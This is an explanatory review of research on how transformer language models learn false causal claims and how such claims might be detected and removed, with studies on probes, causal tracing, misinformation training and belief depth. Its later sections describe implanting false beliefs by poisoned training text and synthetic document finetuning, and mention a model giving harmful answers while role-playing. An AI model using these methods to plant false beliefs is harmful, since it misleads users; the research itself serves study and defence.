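# Detecting and Removing False Causal Claims Learned by Transformer Language Models

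## What a false causal association is and how a transformer holds it

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text from very large collections of it, and nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. Some of what they learn in training is wrong, such as misinformation from the web, a popular misreading of a statistic, or a falsehood that somebody planted on purpose. One kind of error is a false causal association, which is a learned disposition to treat X as a cause of Y when it isn't one. It can appear in a model's answers, its reasoning or the decisions it makes for a user. Research on finding and removing these associations borrows from interpretability (the study of a model's internals), knowledge editing (changing a model's answer about one fact by a small, targeted change, usually to its weights) and unlearning (further training meant to make a model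 lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest). Most of that research deals with false facts in general, and its examples are more often about landmarks and professions than causes.

Suppose a model has learned that copper bracelets cause migraines. When a user complains of headaches, the model advises taking the bracelet off. When a researcher asks for help with a headache study, it lists bracelets among the exposures to measure.

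### Four things the model may have learned

"The model has learned that copper bracelets cause migraines" can describe four quite different situations, and only one of them is the error.

At minimum, the model has learned co-occurrence. The words appear together in its training text, so "migraines" becomes a likely continuation of "copper bracelets". Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) test for this with two ratios in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. The comparison ratio divides the probability of the learned answer by that of another answer of the same type. The negation ratio divides the probability of the learned answer after a plain statement ("copper bracelets cause") by its probability after the denial ("copper bracelets do not cause"). A model that has learned only co-occurrence has a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio close to 1, because adding "not" barely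 changes the probability of the learned answer.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on made-up facts about capital cities and the animals that cities are famous for. Training on ten paraphrases of each plain statement mostly taught the models co-occurrence. LLaMA 3 8B then answered 100% of direct questions correctly, but 38.8% of questions that required combining two facts. When the training passages only implied the facts, through a passing detail such as a shared colour, accuracy on the combined questions rose to 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues did not test causal claims, so extending the result to bracelets is an inference. That inference is slightly weakened because real text contains many sentences of the form "X does not cause Y", and a model that has read both the rumour and the rebuttal could produce a value near 1 for that reason alone.

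A correlational claim would be that people who wear copper bracelets get more migraines than people who don't, or P(migraine | bracelet) > P(migraine | no bracelet). This may well be true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* points out that the inequality is symmetric. If migraines are more likely among bracelet wearers, bracelets are also more likely among people with migraines, so the probabilities alone don't identify the cause. A third factor can also produce the same pattern, as when a falling barometer precedes a storm because low pressure causes both.

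The causal claim also implies that putting a bracelet on someone would raise that person's risk. Language models can distinguish causation from correlation when a prompt spells out the difference. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) wrote short items in which one thing directly causes another, both share a common cause, or the two merely occur together. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "yes, it causes it" to all the direct items and none of the others, with 24 items of each type. However, in a version with more varied wording, accuracy on one kind of correlation-only item fell to 0.375. Since the prompt supplied the causal structure, the result is only weak evidence about whether models make the same distinction in what they learn during training.

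Last, the model may have learned that some people say copper bracelets cause migraines. If the rumour exists, that is correct, and a health assistant needs to know it to answer a worried user. Databases of causal knowledge differ in whether they mark a causal claim as something a source said. *Causals* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds one from news reports, with separate codes for a mention, an observation and a cause that some source stated. CauseNet, a much larger collection drawn from the web, stores everything as "X may cause Y". It therefore contains the claim that vaccination causes autism, as *Influence of Backdoor Paths on Causal Link Prediction* (2024) notes, and this entry is an accurate record of what web pages assert.

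Models also confuse belief with fact in conversation. According to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), a model asked whether a user believes a claim will often fact-check the claim instead. For example, a model asked whether Anna thinks her copper bracelet causes her migraines may answer whether copper can cause migraines.

### Keeping the correlation

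The textbook example of a false cause is ice cream sales, which rise along with drownings because people buy more ice cream and swim more on hot days. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of language models on statistical pitfalls, is named after this example. Wesleyan University's *Confounding* (2021), a set of teaching slides, works through it as a regression in which each data point is a day. An extra thousand dollars of ice cream sales is associated with 0.53 more drownings (p < 0.001). When temperature is added to the regression, the coefficient drops to −0.036 (p = 0.387), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

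After repair, a model that has learned "ice cream causes drowning" should no longer predict that banning ice cream would prevent drownings. It should still predict more drownings in weeks when ice cream sells well, because that correlation is real and a lifeguard service could use it for planning. A repair that made the model treat the two as unrelated would introduce a new error.

*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (2023) uses ice cream sales and shark attacks to show that a causal graph with only those two variables cannot express correlation without causation. The graph must also include their common cause, temperature. In the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's term, temperature "screens off" ice cream sales from shark attacks, meaning that once the temperature is known, ice cream sales carry no further information about shark attacks. Whether a language model's internal associations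 resemble such a graph is an open question, but if they do even roughly, removing a false causal claim while keeping the correlation may also require teaching the model about the common cause.

### Deleting, replacing, reversing

The right repair for the bracelet model depends on how bracelets and migraines are actually related. If they are unrelated, the repair should delete the link so that the model treats bracelets as irrelevant to migraines.

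Suppose instead that the rumour began in a shop where the staff wore copper bracelets and worked under flickering lights, and that the lights caused their headaches. The repair then has to replace the false cause with the true one, so that the model names the lights as the cause. The model may still associate that shop's bracelets with headaches.

Or suppose that people who already have migraines buy copper bracelets as a remedy. The repair then has to reverse the causal direction. The model should expect bracelets to be more common among migraine sufferers and expect no relief from taking one off.

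All three repairs would pass a test that only checks whether the model has stopped saying "copper bracelets cause migraines", so the test can't distinguish between them. Suppression would also pass, even though it only stops the sentence from appearing and leaves the information in the model.

### The triple, and what it leaves out

Researchers who study factual knowledge in language models usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The bracelet claim becomes (copper bracelets, cause, migraines). This notation is handy because a researcher can test a triple directly, by giving the model the subject and relation and measuring the probability of the object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) builds its rank-one editing method, which changes a single weight matrix, around such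 triples.

A triple captures nearly all of a fact about a landmark's location but leaves out most of the content of a causal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "Smoking causes lung cancer" as a general claim about types of event, whereas "Jill's smoking caused her cancer" concerns one person and implies that she both smoked and fell ill. The general claim is also a matter of degree. Many smokers never develop lung cancer, and the claim is that smoking changes the odds. A triple has no slot for the size of the effect, so a bracelet that triggers a migraine every time gets the same triple as one that adds a hundredth of a percent to the risk.

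Causal claims are conditional too. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a supplier that stops delivering disrupts the buyer's production only if the buyer needs that input, has too little in stock and can't find a substitute. Their graph stores the link between the two firms but not these conditions, which must come from another source.

Causal claims also differ from facts like the capital of France in that an effect can have many causes, which matters a good deal for repair. A model that learns to answer "Lyon" for the capital has in effect stopped answering "Paris", but a model can learn that flickering lights cause migraines and still treat copper bracelets as a cause without contradicting itself. Meng and colleagues also found that their method changes a fact in only one direction, so correcting both "the Space Needle is the landmark in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the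 Space Needle" takes two edits. Similarly, a new ending for "migraines come from" could leave the model's ending for "copper bracelets cause" unchanged. The method is least suited to deletion, because it works by making a new object more probable, and a deleted cause has no new object.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its basic training task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The task rewards accurate prediction of the training text, whether or not that text is true. If "migraines" often follows "copper bracelets cause" in the training text, the task rewards giving "migraines" a high probability after those words.

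The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to every vector. In simplified form the equation in Meng and colleagues reads

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is a token's vector after layer l, aₗ is the contribution of attention and mₗ that of a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). Because each layer adds to the vector and doesn't overwrite it, the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

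Attention carries information between positions. In "copper bracelets cause", it adds information that earlier layers computed at "copper" and "bracelets" to the vector at "cause". The MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

Stored associations seem to sit largely in the MLPs. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the MLP's arithmetic in a way that explains why:

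MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The layer compares the input vector x with a long list of keys kᵢ. Each key that matches x gets a positive coefficient, and the function f sets the other coefficients to zero. The layer then outputs a sum of the corresponding values vᵢ, each weighted by its coefficient. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

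A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. A learned claim is therefore probably spread over many memories and several layers, rather than stored in one key for "copper bracelet" whose value pushes towards "migraines". More recent work, such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), presents the memory picture as one interpretation of these layers.

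Causal tracing provides independent support. Meng and colleagues ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every internal vector. They ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. Then they repeated the noisy run, restoring one clean vector at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. The effect peaked in the middle layers.

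A causal claim states that one thing in the world brings about another. The "causal" in causal tracing refers instead to causes inside the network, and the method works just as well on a fact about Seattle as on a claim about what causes migraines. In "causal language model", the word means only that each token's vector can draw on earlier tokens and never on later ones, whatever the training text is about.

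### Weights, activations and finetuning

The matrices that hold the keys and values are weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors that a model computes afresh for each prompt. A false association persists in the weights and appears in the activations. A user who writes "copper bracelets are harmless" in the prompt changes the activations for that conversation but leaves the weights unchanged for the next user.

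Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on new text. Full finetuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original matrices and trains a small correction to them, built from two thin matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 LoRA correction to it needs only 131,072. Zhang and colleagues finetuned their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in full and used LoRA for the 70-billion-parameter one so that the job would fit on a single server. Results on large open models often come from LoRA, so it helps to check which method each experiment used before comparing them.

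### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is true, from a model's activations. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) summarises the procedure, which is to label a set of texts, run them through the model, collect the activations and train the classifier to predict the labels. For an activation vector h, the probe computes σ(w · h + b), where the sigmoid function σ converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

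Probes are useful because a model's activations can encode the right answer even when its output is wrong. Ding and Zhang gave eight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 80 questions set in worlds that defy common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers matched the stated evidence between 35% and 53% of the time, which is about chance. A probe trained only on commonsense questions recovered the right answer from the same models' activations at least 96.9% of the time. The wording of the question accounted for much of the gap. When one of the models had to choose between two arrows, "c → e" and "e → c", it was right 98.8% of the time.

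A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) draws this distinction between correlational and causal probes. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Ding and Zhang erased the direction that separates a causal question from its reversed version, which removed 96% of the difference between the model's responses to the two. The direction therefore plays some part in the computation, but pushing activations along it hardly changed the yes-or-no answers.

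One could train a probe on many true and false causal statements, then use it to classify "copper bracelets cause migraines". This is harder than Ding and Zhang's task because their prompts contained the evidence, whereas the bracelet claim would have to come from the model's weights. Their probes were also sensitive to phrasing, averaging 67% when trained on one sentence template and tested on another.

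## How models learn false causes from text

A model can learn a false cause from text that never states it. Two terms may often appear together, one event may always precede another, or a report may use a word that implies more than the facts support. Experiments on the order of events test causal claims directly, and a study of Facebook posts about Australian bushfires follows a causal story. Most of the other evidence is about capital cities, arithmetic and invented trivia, so applying it to causal claims is an inference.

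### Words that occur together

Suppose the training text contains "copper bracelets cause migraines" in ten different wordings. To predict "migraines", a model only needs a link from "bracelets" to "migraines". Once it has learned that link, its prediction error on those sentences is about as low as it can go, so training no longer pushes it to learn what "cause" adds. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why their models learned so little from plain statements about made-up capitals that could be used in reasoning.

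The passages that only implied the facts removed this shortcut. A passage might read that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. All three cities occur equally often with France, so the model can't identify the capital from word counts and has to use the colour. For LLaMA 3 8B, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 98.8%, and accuracy at naming a city from its famous animal rose from 52.5% to 97.5%. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better with the plain statements, scoring 42.5% on multiple choice, although it was trained with LoRA, which makes the comparison less clear.

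Zhang and colleagues also tested which layers the two kinds of learning depend on, by resetting the trained weights to their old values a few layers at a time and checking which abilities disappeared. After training on plain statements, answering direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Answering multiple-choice questions always depended on the lowest third. They then trained a model on the plain statements, reset the upper two thirds of its layers and trained it again on the same text. Accuracy on questions that combined two facts rose by about 12 percentage points, to 51.2%, still far below the accuracy reached by training on the colour passages. A repair that targets only the middle layers might therefore stop the model from giving a false claim as a direct answer but leave the more usable form of the claim in place, though Zhang and colleagues did not test removing claims.

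Knowledge from ordinary training can have the same defect. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements about cities and countries got negated statements backwards in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The direction in the activations that the probe used for truth encoded whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". Learning from text doesn't always produce this defect, and the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 classified the negated statements perfectly.

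Models also make this mistake about causes. *CLEAR-3K* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if one statement explains another, found that they were more likely to answer yes when the statements shared vocabulary or concepts, whether or not the explanation was genuine. Larger models recognised more of the valid explanations, but they also more often mistook overlap for explanation. If the same bias affects training, a model would favour "cold weather causes colds" over "copper bracelets cause migraines" before seeing any evidence for either. That the bias extends to training is a guess, because the benchmark tests how models judge statements in a prompt.

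### Events in order

The post hoc fallacy is inferring that X caused Y from the fact that X came first. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models commit it when they learn from text.

The researchers generated a causal graph of 100 events and gave the events names like "event67", so that a model could not rely on prior knowledge about them. From the graph they wrote 40,000 short scenarios. For the main test, the scenarios stated the order of events, in sentences such as "event40 happened before event28", but never mentioned causes. They finetuned Llama 2 on 36,000 of the scenarios using LoRA. Then, for pairs of events X and Y, they compared the probabilities the model gave to three options: X causes Y, Y causes X, or there is no causal relation between them. Random guessing would pick each option 33.3% of the time.

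Joshi and colleagues first found that the models had learned which name comes first in a sentence and nothing about time. They call this the position heuristic, and it is a simpler error than the fallacy. When the training sentences always named the earlier event first ("X preceded Y"), the 7-billion-parameter model chose the direction from X to Y in 92.59% of cases if the options were worded "X causes Y", but in only 1.85% if they were worded "Y is caused by X". A model trained on "Y followed X" showed the opposite pattern, with 0% for the first wording and 100% for the second. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models also relied on this heuristic.

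Ordinary text gives some support to the heuristic that the event mentioned first is the cause. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public training corpus, for 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. When cause and effect appeared close together, the cause came first 60.77% of the time. Reversing the order of mention in 10% of the training sentences was enough to weaken the heuristic.

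Once the order of mention was random, the models used the order in which the events happened. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly ruled out the later event as a cause of the earlier one in 76.85% of cases, against 50% for guessing. But models of all three sizes also concluded that the earlier event caused the later one more often than the 33.3% expected by chance, and this rate rose as model size increased from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The paper shows these rates only in a plot. When the only options were "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", the 7-billion-parameter model chose "X causes Y" in 71.29% of cases.

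The same models failed to draw causal conclusions from better evidence. Another training set contained counterfactuals, such as "If X had not happened, and Y had no other causes, Y would not have happened." This is close to a definition of X causing Y. After training on these counterfactuals, the 7-billion-parameter model inferred the cause 28.70% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and the larger models did no better than chance.

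Joshi and colleagues measured the fallacy only on pairs in which X really did cause Y in the hidden graph. The models had no way to determine this, so "X causes Y" was an unjustified inference that happened to be correct. A false causal association would require the same inference about a pair in which one event merely comes first. The models probably make that inference too, because the training text described both kinds of pair in the same sort of sentence, but the reported figures don't include such pairs.

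Finetuning also corrected the fallacy when Joshi and colleagues added explicit causal statements to some of the scenarios. One scenario might say "event10 happened before event12" and "event10 can cause event12", while another gave the order of event6 and event8 and added that event6 does not cause event8. For pairs without such a statement, the model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". These pairs were causal too, so the model had learned that order alone doesn't establish a cause, but not how to tell causes from events that merely come first. This suggests that denials are worth including when cleaning a training corpus, and that they may help with claims beyond the ones they deny.

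Order also affects models that read about causes in a prompt. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) compared several models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some became significantly worse at identifying causal relations when the effect came before the cause in the text, especially when the relation was only implied. All of these models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

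### The wording of a report

During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. According to the police update of 6 January 2020, police had taken legal action against 183 people, which included cautions, and had charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. By overstating the number of alleged arsonists and describing all the legal action as arrests, the posts supported the story that arsonists were to blame for the fires.

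Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained small models on these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral background text. Each condition used the same amount of text and ran three times with different random seeds. The false posts supplied 100 passages, or 1.76% of the training tokens. The paper's main text names a Qwen3.5 model, while its appendix specifies Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers then gave every model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson.

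Models trained on the false posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson. Models trained on corrected posts did so in 3 of 36, and those trained on neutral text in 1 of 36. The three runs on false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 assertions in 12 answers each, while no run in the other two conditions produced more than one. Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in reply to requests that did not mention arson. The claim appeared most often in public briefings, in seven of nine.

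Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. Others put the arrests at 133, 18 or 13. Searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones. The number would also have been an unreliable sign of a false answer, because all the models had read passages that correctly gave 183 as the number of people facing legal action.

The first experiment changed the number and the wording together, so Tian and Rizoiu ran a second one to separate their effects. They wrote passages that gave a count of either 24 or 183 and described either charges over allegedly deliberate fires or arrests for arson. These four combinations and a neutral condition made five kinds of training text. They again did three runs for each kind and asked four new questions per run, which gave 12 answers for each kind.

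| Count in the training text | Wording in the training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | arrests | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | arrests | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| none (neutral text) | none | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Tian and Rizoiu put the 12 earlier requests to the same models. Those trained on "arrests" clearly asserted arrests in 14 of 36 answers at one count and 16 of 36 at the other, while those trained on "charges" never did. Models trained on "charges" correctly described people as charged in at least half of their answers, which no model trained on "arrests" did. One model trained on "arrests" gave the correct number, 24, but said that those people had been arrested for arson.

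With further training, the models gave the false number less often, but their replies led to more wrong outcomes. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models from the first experiment how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, once early in training and once at the end. Replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but most of them changed to 133, which is just as misleading. The researchers also checked whether the count in each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true count exceeds neither. Wrong outcomes on these checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Some of that increase was unrelated to the posts, because wrong outcomes also rose under neutral training, from 55 to 68. The same paper reports a similar mismatch between answers and decisions in a game about capital cities.

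Models trained on corrected posts mostly got the legal wording right, but they gave a wrong number of charges in 18 of 36 answers, compared with 17 after training on false posts and 2 after training on neutral ones. A prompt that explained the difference between the legal categories removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers that Tian and Rizoiu checked, but this fix works only while the prompt is in use.

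This is the closest thing available to an experiment on a real false cause, but it covers only one story and small models, with 12 answers in each cell of the table. The annotators scored whether an answer said that police had arrested people for arson. A reader would conclude from such an answer that arsonists caused the fires, but the main result doesn't measure that belief separately. The arrest wording also changed the length of the passages, which could have had some effect. Still, the difference between 15 of 24 answers and 0 of 24, in the same direction in all three runs, is hard to attribute to passage length.

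The copper-bracelet rumour could spread in the same way. Someone might read a clinic's note that 24 patients with migraines wore copper bracelets, then post that the bracelets gave 24 patients migraines. A fact-check would confirm the number, but the word "gave" would add a false causal claim.

### Repetition

Companies often update a model by continuing its training on newer text, which can repeat the same rumour many times. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, simulated this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired simple facts with plausible wrong answers, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, and wrote each version in several formats, including an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a forum post. The facts covered general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation, but none of the examples they give is a causal claim.

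The experiment varied the share of the training text that gave the wrong answer. At 10%, the models gave the wrong answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they did so 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more the rate passed 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, which is less precise than the detailed results. The 50% result suggests that the models' prior knowledge favoured the right answer, since the new text was evenly split between the two.

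The proportion of unclear answers stayed roughly constant throughout. The models mostly switched from right to wrong answers without becoming uncertain first, so monitoring for growing uncertainty would have revealed little. Preferences tended to hold steady over many checkpoints and then flip suddenly. With entirely false text, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. Preferences shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, although one might expect frequent facts to be better protected.

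Churina and colleagues found the wrong preference mostly in the late layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues located new associations in the middle and lower layers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues reset weights to see which ones held the new knowledge. Churina and colleagues replaced activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. This shows where the model expresses a preference, which may not be where training stored it.

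The experiment's main weakness is that its training text contained only the target facts. In a real update, a false claim would make up a tiny share of the text, which would include millions of unrelated documents. The percentages are therefore best read as the balance between true and false statements about one topic. For an obscure topic such as copper bracelets and migraines, a few enthusiasts could plausibly write 90% of the text about it.

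### Novelty

Strangeness also helps a claim last in a model, at least as a string of words. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) wrote five absurd paragraphs, named Outlandish, including one in which mammals came from the planet Uranus 79 million years ago. For each paragraph, they made a mundane version that used the same keywords sensibly and a jumbled version with the words in random order. They inserted these texts while finetuning an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model on an unrelated task, then continued training without them.

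The model could still predict keywords from the absurd paragraphs 10,000 steps later, in some cases after only ten exposures. It forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much faster. Sun and colleagues say the model retains text best when it falls between the ordinary and the random. Five paragraphs is a small sample. A couple of them use causal language (laughter defeats "psychic imps" by causing hiccups), but the test was whether the model could fill in the keywords, and a model that had learned only which words occur together would pass it.

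The absurd facts also leaked. After learning about the mammals from Uranus, the model used 79 for how fast mammals run and how far they travelled. A larger follow-up measured this leakage, which Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call priming. They had models from three families learn 1,320 short texts one at a time, each with a keyword such as "vermilion". The priming score is the average, over a set of related prompts, of

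P(keyword | prompt) after learning ÷ P(keyword | prompt) before learning

After a model was trained on text associating joy with the colour vermilion, it also suggested vermilion as the colour of sand and polluted water. The best predictor of this effect, called priming, was the probability the model assigned to the keyword (here, "vermilion") in its sentence before that training. Priming occurred mostly when this probability was below about one in a thousand.

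If this holds for causes, learning a surprising false claim may also lead to errors on other subjects. A model that gave "migraines" a very low probability after "copper bracelets cause" might, after training on that claim, start naming migraines as an effect of other things. Removing only the bracelet claim would leave those errors in place. Priming was much stronger on prompts with the same theme than on others, which suggests where to look for such errors.

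Both papers also tried to limit the harm during training by discarding some of the weight changes. The 2024 method periodically discarded the smallest 85% of the accumulated changes, which erased the planted paragraph from the model while barely affecting the main task. The 2025 method discarded the largest changes from learning a text, which reduced leakage while preserving what the model had learned of the text. Together with a second technique, which rewrites the text to make the keyword less surprising, it reduced leakage by 50–95%. The methods differ partly because the planted paragraph in the 2024 paper was a small part of the training data, so it contributed little to the total weight change.

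### Coherence

Novelty alone can't explain why models learn false claims, since they also learned the wrong answers in *Layer of Truth*, which were plausible. Another factor is whether the false statements agree with one another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

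The usual way to score such a model is to check whether it finds the correct solution more probable than one wrong solution, and Krestnikov shows why this is misleading. Suppose half of the text gives the right answer and the other half is divided equally among ten wrong ones. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. It would win every comparison without any preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

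share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only copied frequencies would now score exactly 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share, a modest preference. The usual comparison would have reported 87.4%. Smaller models showed no preference on this corpus. With the consistent false rule, no model from 3.5 to 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. In larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was about 55–57% against random errors and about 50% against the consistent rule.

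The models learned a consistent false system as readily as the true one when both were equally common. When the false system was more common, they preferred it, choosing it in 90% of comparisons when there were four false solutions for every true one. The result also held for Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov swapped names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models chose the original paragraph over the altered one about half the time.

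Krestnikov first proposed an explanation based on compression. A true rule covers many cases at once, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so a model under pressure to predict efficiently should favour the truth, except against a falsehood that is just as compact. Two experiments designed to confirm this did not, and Krestnikov now treats it as a motivation rather than a measured mechanism. Predictability did shift the correct share. In one test, a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, a connection the models could learn, and the correct share fell to about 43–45%. That may reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic more than a pull towards the false answer, since the correct solution still beat the particular wrong one in the training text.

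None of this concerns causes, but false causal claims often come as systems. If every text on a subject blames copper for migraines, joint pain and poor sleep, one false rule predicts all of it. If different texts blame copper, magnets or the clasp, no single false rule predicts them all, and the truth has a small advantage. By this account, training would filter out a theory with a single false cause less easily than a set of contradictory rumours.

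Krestnikov also reports an exception, a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution and left the remaining steps correct. With this rule the models did favour the truth, with a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that models will favour a falsehood as much as the truth.

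## Believing a claim and merely repeating it

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term belief depth for how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. Two models may both answer yes when asked whether copper bracelets cause migraines, but differ in belief depth. One plans a headache study without mentioning bracelets and backs down when a user objects. The other advises a clinic to ban bracelets and defends the advice when a doctor doubts it.

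Belief depth has three parts. Generality is how broadly the model uses a claim in related tasks and reasoning, including tasks that never mention it. Robustness is how well the claim holds up when a user challenges it or the model scrutinizes it in longer reasoning. Internal representation is how closely the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements, which researchers usually check with linear probes.

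A shallow claim may need only a corrected answer, and asking the model directly can show whether the correction worked. If the claim is deep, the model may learn to answer no when asked whether bracelets cause migraines but still advise the clinic to ban them. The repair then has to correct such uses of the claim too, and the tests have to include tasks that don't ask about it. These conclusions are inferences, because Slocum and colleagues implanted claims and did not try to remove them.

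### Dispositions and pretence

Some researchers doubt that models have beliefs at all. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, checkable beliefs. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) accepts that the question is open and defines belief in a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. That definition is enough for removal, because a user who gets bad advice about bracelets is no better off if the model only had a disposition to give it.

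Pretence is a harder problem, because a model that plays along with a claim also behaves consistently with it. The Alignment Forum post shows this with a false claim about honey spoiling. It compares a Llama 3.3 70B model finetuned on 10,000 documents that mentioned the claim with the original model, instructed to pretend that the claim was true. Both were given the four tests that Wang and colleagues had used: two kinds of multiple-choice question, an open question, and a choice between full descriptions of the true and false versions. The finetuned model scored between 48% and 78%, while the pretending model scored 100% on all four.

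Slocum and colleagues found two ways to tell pretence from belief. When they told a model that was only pretending to believe a claim to scrutinise its reasoning, it often dropped the claim, while models finetuned on the claim mostly kept it. Similar instructions had barely weakened the effect of the honey prompt, so the wording probably matters. They also wrote scenarios in which acting on the false claim would hurt someone. In these scenarios, the pretending model gave up moderately plausible claims much more often than the finetuned one did.

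The harm test comes from the Alignment Forum post, where it worked less well. The author trained a model to believe that bleach is a good sports drink and expected it to stand out from the models that were only pretending, but the result was unclear. One commenter suggested that the model had not learned the claim properly. The author also found that the reasoning model R1 gave harmful answers while role-playing, even when the prompt marked the situation as fictional, so a harmful answer doesn't prove that a model believes the claim.

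Whether a model acts on a claim can also depend on the persona in its prompt. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained that model on documents stating that a certain claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted on the claim only when the prompt called it Qwen3. A test that used only one persona could therefore fail to detect that a model had learned the bracelet claim.

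### Synthetic document finetuning

Most experiments on belief depth implant claims by synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a claim as true. The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted this way include the causal claim that traders place their orders at particular prices because the human brain likes the proportions of the Fibonacci sequence.

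The procedure begins with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The Fibonacci claim's context includes an invented discovery in 2018, an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans that supply a mechanism, and a hedge fund that improved its predictions by 23%. This detail makes the claim more believable and determines what follows from it. A triple such as (Fibonacci ratios, influence, traders) would omit much of it.

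Wang and colleagues then reduce the context to a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then proposes specific documents of each type and writes them in full.

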